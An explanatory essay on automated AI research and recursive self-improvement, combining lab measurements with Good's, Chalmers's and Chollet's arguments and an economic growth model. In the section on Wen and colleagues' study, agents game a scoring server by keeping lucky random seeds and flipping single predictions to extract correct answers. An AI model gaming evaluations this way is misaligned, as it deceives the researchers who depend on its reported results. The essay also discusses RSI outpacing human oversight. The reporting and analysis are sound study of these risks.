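# Would AI labs restrain automated AI research, and what is the risk of unchecked recursive self-improvement?

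## What are automated AI research and recursive self-improvement?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development ("AI research" for short), the work of making AI systems better. This work covers ideas, code, experiments, data, training and evaluation. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the loop that can follow, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build still better ones. The idea is about sixty years old and was a thought experiment for most of that time. It now describes, at least in part, how frontier labs work. These are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that AI systems now produce most of the code inside these companies, which aim to automate AI research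 itself.

### How labs make a frontier model

These models are large neural networks. Each consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input, such as a question or a file of code, into an output. Building a model means finding good values for the weights.

Labs begin with pretraining, in which the network predicts each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text and code. A program compares each prediction with what actually comes next and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. Thousands of chips repeat this step for weeks or months. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues text, so it may well answer a question with another question.

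Post-training turns this raw model into one that follows instructions and carries out tasks. People write good answers and grade the model's own, and further training adjusts the weights so that the model gives answers more like the ones they wrote or preferred. When a computer can check the result, as with a mathematics problem or a program that must pass tests, the model makes many attempts and learns from whether they succeed. According to Chan and colleagues, recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on such fast, automatic feedback. Throughout, staff test the model on benchmarks (standard sets of problems) and check for dangerous abilities and for misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

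Labs can't predict from theory which mix of data, network design and training recipe will work best, so they find out by experiment. They train many smaller models, compare them and extrapolate the results to full size. This takes far more computing power ("compute") than training the final model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the other 90% went into training that never directly shaped a public product.

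Labs use training compute to build models, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models. They once used inference mainly to serve customers. Now that AI systems do research, inference compute also limits how many AI workers a lab can put on a problem, because each worker is a running copy of a model. Almost nothing is known about how much labs spend on inference for their own research, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it.

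People enter in two roles, on the account that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark give in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and work out what to try next. A good deal of this effort goes into algorithmic efficiency, which is a measure of how little training compute a lab needs to reach a given level of capability. The gains have been large. Better algorithms cut the training time for matching GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, on a simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues use. (It counts only how well the model predicts text, so it is a partial measure of progress.)

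For one small improvement of this kind, a researcher might suspect that removing repetitive web pages from the pretraining data would help. Somebody then has to write the filter, run it, train one small model on the filtered data and another on the original, compare their scores, judge whether the difference would hold at full scale, and get the change included in the next large training run. Automating AI research means handing some or all of these steps to AI systems. From 2023 to 2025, the researcher might have asked a chatbot for part of the filter's code and pasted it into an editor. By mid-2026, according to Favaro and Clark, agents (models that can act on a computer as well as answer questions) could run the code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

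### From data filters to full RSI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in November 2026 that people too often treat RSI as something that either is or is not happening (Amodei, 2026; passage reproduced in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He describes a broad spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data and to speed up the mathematical operations that their chips perform, which he calls mundane. At the other end is what he calls "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, "all without any human intervention and understanding". Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do this but may be able to in the near future, and that any company that did it would be acting dangerously.

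The main thing that changes between the two ends is how much people still decide. Favaro and Clark compare this to an employee's career. A newcomer gets a specific task, such as repairing a broken export button. Someone with more experience gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and chooses the method. The most senior people decide which problems to work on. A lab can hand the first kind of work entirely to AI while keeping the last entirely for itself, and most of the interesting cases lie between those two kinds of work.

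Any yes-or-no definition of RSI is flawed. If every contribution by AI to AI research counts, then RSI began years ago and few people minded. The term would also hardly describe anything unusual, since better computer chips have long powered the tools used to design the next chips. Cunningham and colleagues remark that a definition this broad could cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity.

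If instead only full autonomy counts as RSI, a lab where AI systems do nearly everything while a few people pick the directions and judge the results does not qualify. Yet such a lab might already move much faster than its predecessors, and its staff might follow only a small part of what it does. Favaro and Clark treat this kind of lab as a distinct possible future, and they think it is the most likely one. A rule that applied only to full RSI would take effect after much of the change had happened. This seems to be Amodei's practical reason for insisting on a spectrum, since he wants a principled way to draw a line somewhere between the extremes.

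Cunningham and colleagues use the term "R&D automatability" for the point at which AI can make technological improvements on its own, at least as good as those of human researchers and at equal cost. They add that research could be automatable without being automated, because slow adoption or regulation could keep humans involved. A company's decision to hold back could have the same effect.

### Rival meanings of the terms

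The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that the machine could design better machines and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. That conclusion is disputed, and Cunningham and colleagues, who quote Good's sentence, think the explosion may not follow. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" seems to have come later. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, with popularising it in the 2000s and think he may have coined it.

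Yudkowsky opened *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with Good's paragraph and recast the issue as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking power a mind gains by using what it has to make better minds. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a collection of rival definitions, includes Yudkowsky's and one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in which an early AI designs an improved version of itself and the process may continue until it results in an intelligence explosion.

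The "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is ambiguous. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes an "easy" kind, in which AI systems take over research from humans and develop other, better AI systems, from a "hard" kind, in which a system redesigns itself and keeps its memories and goals. Frontier labs describe the easy kind. A model works on its replacement, and nothing in the process guarantees that the replacement will share the model's aims.

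Current usage is also inconsistent. Favaro and Clark reserve RSI for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and in June 2026 they wrote that "we are not there yet". Three months later, Amodei (2026), the head of their company, Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that RSI was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. The two statements are compatible because Amodei used the term more broadly, to mean AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, with or without human involvement. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison uses it about as loosely, for AI systems that "help train their successors". When OpenAI published two pieces about RSI in 2026, Willison (2026) suggested that the term had become the company's new "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), an older label whose meaning is equally uncertain.

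The term "intelligence explosion" has a similar problem. Chan and colleagues use it for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. At ten times the present pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. They concede that a precise test for such an explosion has yet to be worked out. Cunningham and colleagues use the term for something much more extreme, AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Exponential growth never does this, however fast it is. It would happen if capability doubled in twelve months, then again in six, then in three, and so on, because infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. No physical process can keep this up for long, because researchers must solve some problems one after another and hardware can only run so fast. The strict definition is mathematically clear, but an observer can't use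 it to tell whether an explosion has begun.

Favaro and Clark's definition concerns who does the research, while the one from Chan and colleagues, who include Clark, concerns how fast it progresses. AI research could become fully automated without speeding up much if new ideas became hard enough to find. It could also speed up sharply while a few people still approved each new model.

From here on, RSI has its broad meaning, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems that in turn help build still better ones. Full RSI is the extreme case, in which AI systems design and build their successors without human involvement. An intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues use the term, is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Self-sustaining acceleration, which is central to Cunningham and colleagues' analysis, is a weaker condition in which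 progress keeps speeding up while human labour and compute stay fixed.

### Software and hardware

AI could speed up its own development by improving software or hardware, meaning the quality and quantity of chips. Chan and colleagues define software to include the data, algorithms, code and processes of AI research, so it covers better training environments, better management of research and entirely new approaches to AI. If a model rewrites the code that performs a chip's mathematical operations, the advance is in software even though the chip does more useful work, because the chip itself hasn't changed. Helping to design a new chip would be an advance in hardware.

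Software loops are faster because software improvements don't have to be manufactured. A lab can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, and a more efficient way of running models gives it more AI workers on the chips it already owns. A better chip design has to go through manufacturing and data centre construction, which typically takes years. There are also economic loops, in which more capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute, which makes AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues expect these to be slower than the algorithmic loop, although they are already operating at the level of individual companies.

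Even fast recursive self-improvement would take time, because a big training run can last three months or more and the next model doesn't exist until it finishes. Labs can partly get around this delay by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either can go. A software loop also doesn't give the lab more chips, and every experiment has to run on the ones it has. A software-driven intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms, data and code alone, without more or better chips. Most of the current argument is about whether one is possible.

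The software route is also harder for outsiders to oversee, because it is less visible than building factories and power lines. Labs often use their newest models inside the company (internal deployment) before releasing them publicly. Chan and colleagues warn that a lab could therefore automate much of its research without outsiders noticing.

### The two questions

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, left unchecked, could outpace the ability to understand and control AI systems, and so "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

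The risk depends on restraint because much of it comes from how a lab runs the loop: whether people still understand what a new model is, and how long they test it before letting it work on the next one. Restraint also depends on the risk. A lab that holds back gives up little if the loop is weak, but the world also gains little. If the loop is strong, holding back could prevent a great deal of harm, but the lab could also lose its place among the leaders within months. Much therefore depends on what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, or how much an improvement in today's models adds to the capabilities of the next generation. They consider its strength hard to estimate.

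## How much AI research do AI systems already do?

By late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the frontier labs and run many of the experiments, usually on problems that people have chosen. How much this speeds up the research is far less certain. Survey estimates of uplift (how many times as much work a researcher gets done with AI as without it) range from about 1.4 to 4, and they are based on respondents' beliefs about their own productivity. Most other figures come from the labs, which count things that are easier to record than progress, such as lines of code or hours of running time.

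### Code

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, an agent that edits and runs code. Anthropic calculates the share by tracing merged lines back to Claude. Favaro and Clark think the figure is conservative, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and because the lines not traced to Claude include code that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

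The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could first run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. That timing makes AI the obvious cause. But Favaro and Clark write that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

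Lines of code are a misleading measure of AI's contribution because AI has made them so easy to produce. Engineers can ask an agent for a long version of a tool that they would have kept short or not built if they had to type every line. In a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, the author guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because so much of the extra code would have very little value. Engineers also spend time on work other than writing code. If writing code took 40% of the working week and AI cut that to zero, with nothing to check afterwards, an engineer would get through only about 1.7 times as much work.

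One of Anthropic's examples shows how hard the gain is to value. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Favaro and Clark list it among the work that would not otherwise have happened, so it was presumably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

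The code seems reasonably good. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Claude also reviews proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat site. People review code too, but they can't keep up with the amount that is now submitted.

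Google gives less detail. Chan and colleagues quote a statement in which it says it uses AI in "almost all work that involves writing code or configuration", though how much it uses AI varies with the task.

### Delegated work

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its total research and development that Claude completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues take the figure from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Favaro and Wright. Campbell (2026) reported it in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, but "leads" may suggest too much, because Claude can carry out a piece of work from start to finish without having decided that it was worth doing.

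Any such percentage depends on how a company divides research into pieces and how it distinguishes close from high-level supervision. But if Anthropic made those choices the same way throughout, they can't easily explain a rise from 1% to 26% in five months.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days per human workday by mid-August. Before June, their total running time had been shorter than the hours that people worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output for every day of human work, but OpenAI measured running time, not output. Six hours that an agent spends on a dead end count as much as six hours spent on a discovery, so the figure could overstate the agents' output. It could also understate it, since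 an agent may do in an hour what takes a person a day.

Agent use is very uneven. By mid-August the median member of the research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and a member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The organisation includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the median member may not be a scientist.

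OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch post for a family of models released in July, reports the steepest rise, a 100-fold increase over the previous six months in the share of research compute used for internal coding inference (running models that write code for the company's own staff). Since a share can't exceed 100%, this one must have started at 1% or less. Cunningham and colleagues, who quote the figure, still assume that inference is a small part of research spending compared with researchers and experiments. OpenAI cautions that such figures "do not measure research progress on their own".

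The same caution applies to a paper on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that The Next Web covered. Nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees now use Codex, up from roughly 40% in August 2025, and requests for tasks of eight hours or more grew almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. The 98% includes employees outside research. All the numbers come from OpenAI, and The Next Web points out that the company has a financial interest in promoting Codex.

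According to OpenAI's records, its researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, although the company also had much more compute by then. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments. OpenAI concludes that it has built the "automated research intern" it had promised for September. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

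The phrase "under human direction" matters a great deal in that definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but among the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and presumably keep many that they expect agents to fail.

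Anthropic reports a similar trend under a stricter definition of success, which counts a session only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. By this measure, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, compared with about 26% half a year earlier. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the affected computers and little else. In about two hours, Claude tested the settings one at a time, found an obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. A Claude model judges all these sessions, so the 76% depends on how well Claude recognises its own failures.

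### Experiments with a fixed goal

The evidence is strongest where someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

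Favaro and Clark warn that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and engineers have already tuned a frontier lab's real training code heavily, so a 52-fold speedup on this task doesn't mean that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times faster. The comparisons are more reliable, because the models and the human all started from the same code. On this kind of task, Claude went from slightly below a skilled researcher's result to far beyond it within a year.

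OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, with making several improvements on its own to the software that runs OpenAI's models in production. On OpenAI's internal tests of AI research skills, Sol averaged 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Its scores varied widely between tests. It scored 61% on a test of writing efficient code for chips but under 10% on one named after NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, where Terra, a cheaper GPT-5.6 model, did better.

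Optimising code is a narrow part of research. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested AI agents on a broader task in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

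The researchers used two small open models, a teacher and a student about eight times its size. The student had to learn which of two chatbot replies people prefer, using only the teacher's unreliable labels. A method's score is the share of the performance gap it recovers. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers reached 80%, a method that brought the student to 70% would score 0.5.

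Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed their own ideas, trained models, shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server for scoring.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two people put in about 112 hours over the week, assuming eight-hour days, and they were tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so the test served partly as practice. They exploited this in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some tried many random starting points and kept those that happened to score well. Some worked out correct answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose.

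Even so, cheating doesn't explain the whole result, because the agents' best method also worked on new sets of mathematics and coding problems with only minor tuning. A different method worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading ideas, which had scored 0.78 in the original setting, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they set it up poorly, since they tried only one simple way of reading off the model's preferences. One attempt with one idea isn't enough to tell whether the agents' findings transfer to large models, but it does show that they don't transfer automatically.

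People also contributed more than the phrase "automated researcher" suggests. They picked the problem, built the datasets, defined the score and gave each agent a different rough direction to start from. Agents without an assigned direction soon settled on a few similar ideas and got worse results.

### Choosing the next step

Much of research consists of small decisions about what to try next. To test how well models make these decisions, Anthropic looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unproductive direction, showed various models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better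 step. It preferred the step from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the step from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

Anthropic had chosen these moments because the human's choice was poor, and a poor choice is much easier to beat than a typical one, so the result doesn't show that the models have better judgement than humans. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the human's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

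An ordinary day of research contains both kinds of moment and many in between, so neither number describes it. As a rough estimate, if every decision belonged to one of the two groups, the model would win more than half of them only if the researchers had gone wrong about two thirds of the time. Anthropic's researchers surely go wrong less often than that. The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months is more informative than either level, since the models all faced the same moments. It fits with other signs of progress in judgement. In a 2025 study that Chan and colleagues cite, for example, AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work.

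### Benchmarks and real work

Public benchmarks would suggest that people have very little left to do. Within two years, models went from scores in the low single digits to nearly full marks on SWE-bench, which tests whether they can fix real bugs in open-source software. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce the results of published papers, scores rose from about 20% to nearly full marks in fifteen months. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops to half. That length rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

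Benchmark tasks differ from research in ways that favour the models. Their designers need problems with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and much of research has neither. Passing the checks may not be enough even for code. Chan and colleagues point to a 2026 study by Whitfill and colleagues whose title gives its finding: *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a codebase, and "main" is the version that everyone shares.)

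AI systems still have trouble debugging research systems. In the safety reports that labs publish with new models, Cunningham and colleagues found that AI systems generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but solved few complex debugging problems. Models have since improved. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on OpenAI's internal debugging test in July 2026, up from 50% for GPT-5.5. Yet Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, still records failures on debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

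Feedback probably accounts for much of the difference. In an optimisation problem, the model gets a score after each attempt. A faulty research system may just produce slightly disappointing results, so someone has to notice that something is wrong before looking for the cause. The faults in the training jobs that Claude repaired at Anthropic were easier to notice because the jobs crashed.

### How much faster do researchers work?

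In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was "somewhat lower", partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

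A 2025 METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gives good reason to doubt such answers. METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is only of historical interest. The misjudgement matters more, because the programmers were wrong even about the direction of the effect when they had just finished the work.

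METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, raises the same problem with surveys of this kind. Respondents have to imagine how long their work would have taken without a tool they now use all day. They may also count work the tool produced that they would never have bothered to do by hand. The review covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which came before Mythos Preview.

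In METR's own 2026 survey, technical workers estimated the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues compare this result with Anthropic's and find both magnitudes hard to interpret. METR asked about the value of people's work, Anthropic asked about output, and the respondents had different jobs and used different models. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, then one of the strongest models, and work in a company organised around using it. They might well gain more than other people, but they may also be more inclined to believe that they do.

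Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the fourfold figure, and says powerful AI should be expected much sooner if it were true. Redwood and Anthropic also disagree widely about how much uplift it would take to double the pace of AI progress. The post argues for credible measurements of uplift inside the labs, which it describes as hard but feasible. A lab could randomly assign models of different strength to its teams and compare what the teams achieve. Until a lab publishes a measurement like this, an uplift of around 2x is easier to defend than 4x for researchers in general, and the figure for Anthropic's own researchers could be anywhere between the two.

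### What people still do

OpenAI wrote in September 2026, "People still set our research priorities." People also judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. This is weaker evidence than it seems that people do the planning, because OpenAI counted tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. Planning would make up a small share of tokens whoever did it, since a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the code for it runs to thousands of lines.

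Favaro and Clark also think people still have an advantage in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. They aren't sure how much this advantage matters, because they argue that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is already good at. Wen and colleagues question whether research taste is needed at all if agents can cheaply try a wide enough range of ideas. Their study only partly supports this, because people had to supply the range of ideas.

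Wen and colleagues think the scarce skill becomes designing a test on which agents can keep improving for days without learning to cheat. People then have to check what the agents produce. This has been manageable so far, and the researchers spent far less time understanding the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect checking to become harder as agents find methods that score well but that nobody can easily follow.

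AI systems already do some of the daily work of AI research. One Anthropic employee described days when everything runs smoothly and their own effort seems pointless, and other days when everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

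## Would an AI that can design a better AI set off an intelligence explosion?

An AI that can design a better AI would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion. If AI systems could do all of AI research, a lab could put them to work on their successors, and progress would probably jump. Whether it then kept speeding up would depend on how much extra research each improvement made possible and how much harder the next improvement was to find. Philosophers debated this for decades, and economists now have a fairly simple model of it, in which the answer depends mostly on one number.

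### Good's argument

Good made the argument twice. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". The better-known version, from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
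2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine could do the same, and so could its successors, so there would be an intelligence explosion.

The first premise is a definition and the second is hard to dispute. The next two steps work if being better at design means finding designs that people can't find at all, rather than finding the same ones sooner. The last step has a gap, because the fact that a machine can design a better one doesn't show how much better it will be or how long the work will take.

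Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 10% more intelligent, the next adds 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the original. Or suppose every redesign adds 10% but takes twice as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the tenth takes 512 years. Both cases fit Good's premises. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the intelligence explosion hypothesis, describes it as the much stronger claim that AI's intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond its makers'.

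### Attempts to fill the gap

One early attempt to fill Good's gap relied on speed. If AI systems design computer chips, faster chips make the designers faster, so the next generation of chips arrives sooner. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out this argument in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in a 1996 article that he later marked obsolete. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, each later one takes half as long as the last, and speed goes to infinity within four years. The argument fills the gap only by assuming that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking.

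By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as an open problem. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the problem as a ratio, in which a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. When the system does its own design work, effort rises with intelligence. An explosion then occurs only if recalcitrance doesn't rise even faster, which can't be determined from the ratio alone.

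The most careful verbal version of the argument is in philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010). He calls AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human "AI+", and AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse "AI++". To get from AI+ to AI++, he requires each system to exceed its maker by at least some fixed amount, which rules out the shrinking steps of 10%, 5% and 2.5%. Enough such steps must reach AI++. The argument is valid, but it now depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

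Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he finds the thesis plausible. He argues that small differences in design ability seem to produce huge differences in what people design, and he compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. This is rather weak evidence, because Turing worked at the very start of a field, when the largest discoveries were still available. An explosion would need the hundredth improvement to come as readily as the first.

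The journal that published the article also ran 26 responses to it. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected that the whole argument might depend on it. He also repeated a parody he had heard from a teacher in one of his audiences. Suppose a "superteacher" surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. Hardly anyone expects one, probably because the human brain is limited. Those limits may not apply to AI, but the parody shows that an argument of this form depends on a further fact about the activity.

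Chalmers thought diminishing returns were less likely to prevent an intelligence explosion than a decision by people, or by the AI systems themselves, not to build the next system.

### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, objected to the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, other people and a culture as well as a brain, so improving the brain alone would achieve little. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and that children who grow up without human company don't develop ordinary human abilities. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that the bottleneck on human intelligence is currently the environment, not the brain.

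Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. His reply to the theorem is convincing because most of the "possible problems" in that average have no pattern, whereas the real world is full of patterns. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin with that bias. A rule that learns from past flips does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works on coins with any other bias. The second rule is more general in the sense that matters, and people are more general than octopuses in the same sense, which is why people have walked on the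 Moon.

The point about surroundings is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it went far beyond human level without using any of the human games its predecessor had learned from. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can simulate a whole game with very little computation, so AlphaGo Zero had all the environment it needed. An AI researcher usually has to run an experiment to find out whether an idea works.

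Chalmers had already answered a similar objection in 2012, writing that if a body and a culture are crucial to intelligence, people can give an AI those as well. Labs have since done something like this by training models on an enormous amount of human writing and giving them code, computers and other agents to work with. This makes Chollet's "impossibility" too strong. A narrower form of his claim about the bottleneck still holds, because a lab's automated researchers may be short of chips and experiments however clever they become. A forum post recommending his essay, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, highlights the related point that exponential growth may run into exponential bottlenecks. If each step up in intelligence is harder than the last, growing ability might produce only steady progress, depending on the relative size of the two effects.

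### The mathematics of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let $A$ be the level of technology, in this case algorithmic efficiency, and let $E$ be research effort. Technology then improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta E^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

The constant $\delta$ sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress; if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\phi$ (phi) measures how past progress affects new progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries make new ones easier and negative if the easy ideas are running out.

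Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the proportional growth rate, $g$:

$$g = \delta E^{\lambda} A^{\phi - 1}$$

If $\phi$ is below 1, a fixed number of human researchers produces slower and slower proportional growth, so the number of researchers has to keep rising to hold growth steady.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to run one AI researcher, the lab can run twice as many. Research effort then grows in proportion to efficiency, so $E = kA$ for some constant $k$. Substituting this into the growth rate, and collecting the constants into $c$, gives

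$$g = c A^{\lambda + \phi - 1}$$

The growth rate rises with $A$ if the exponent is positive, which means that $\lambda$ must be larger than $1 - \phi$. Here $\lambda$ measures how much the extra AI researchers help and $1 - \phi$ measures how quickly they use up the easier ideas. Their ratio is the returns to research effort:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{1 - \phi}$$

Roughly, $r$ is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If $r$ is below 1, efficiency keeps improving but its growth rate falls. If $r$ is 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate. If $r$ is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, so the growth rate rises. Good's premises are compatible with all three cases.

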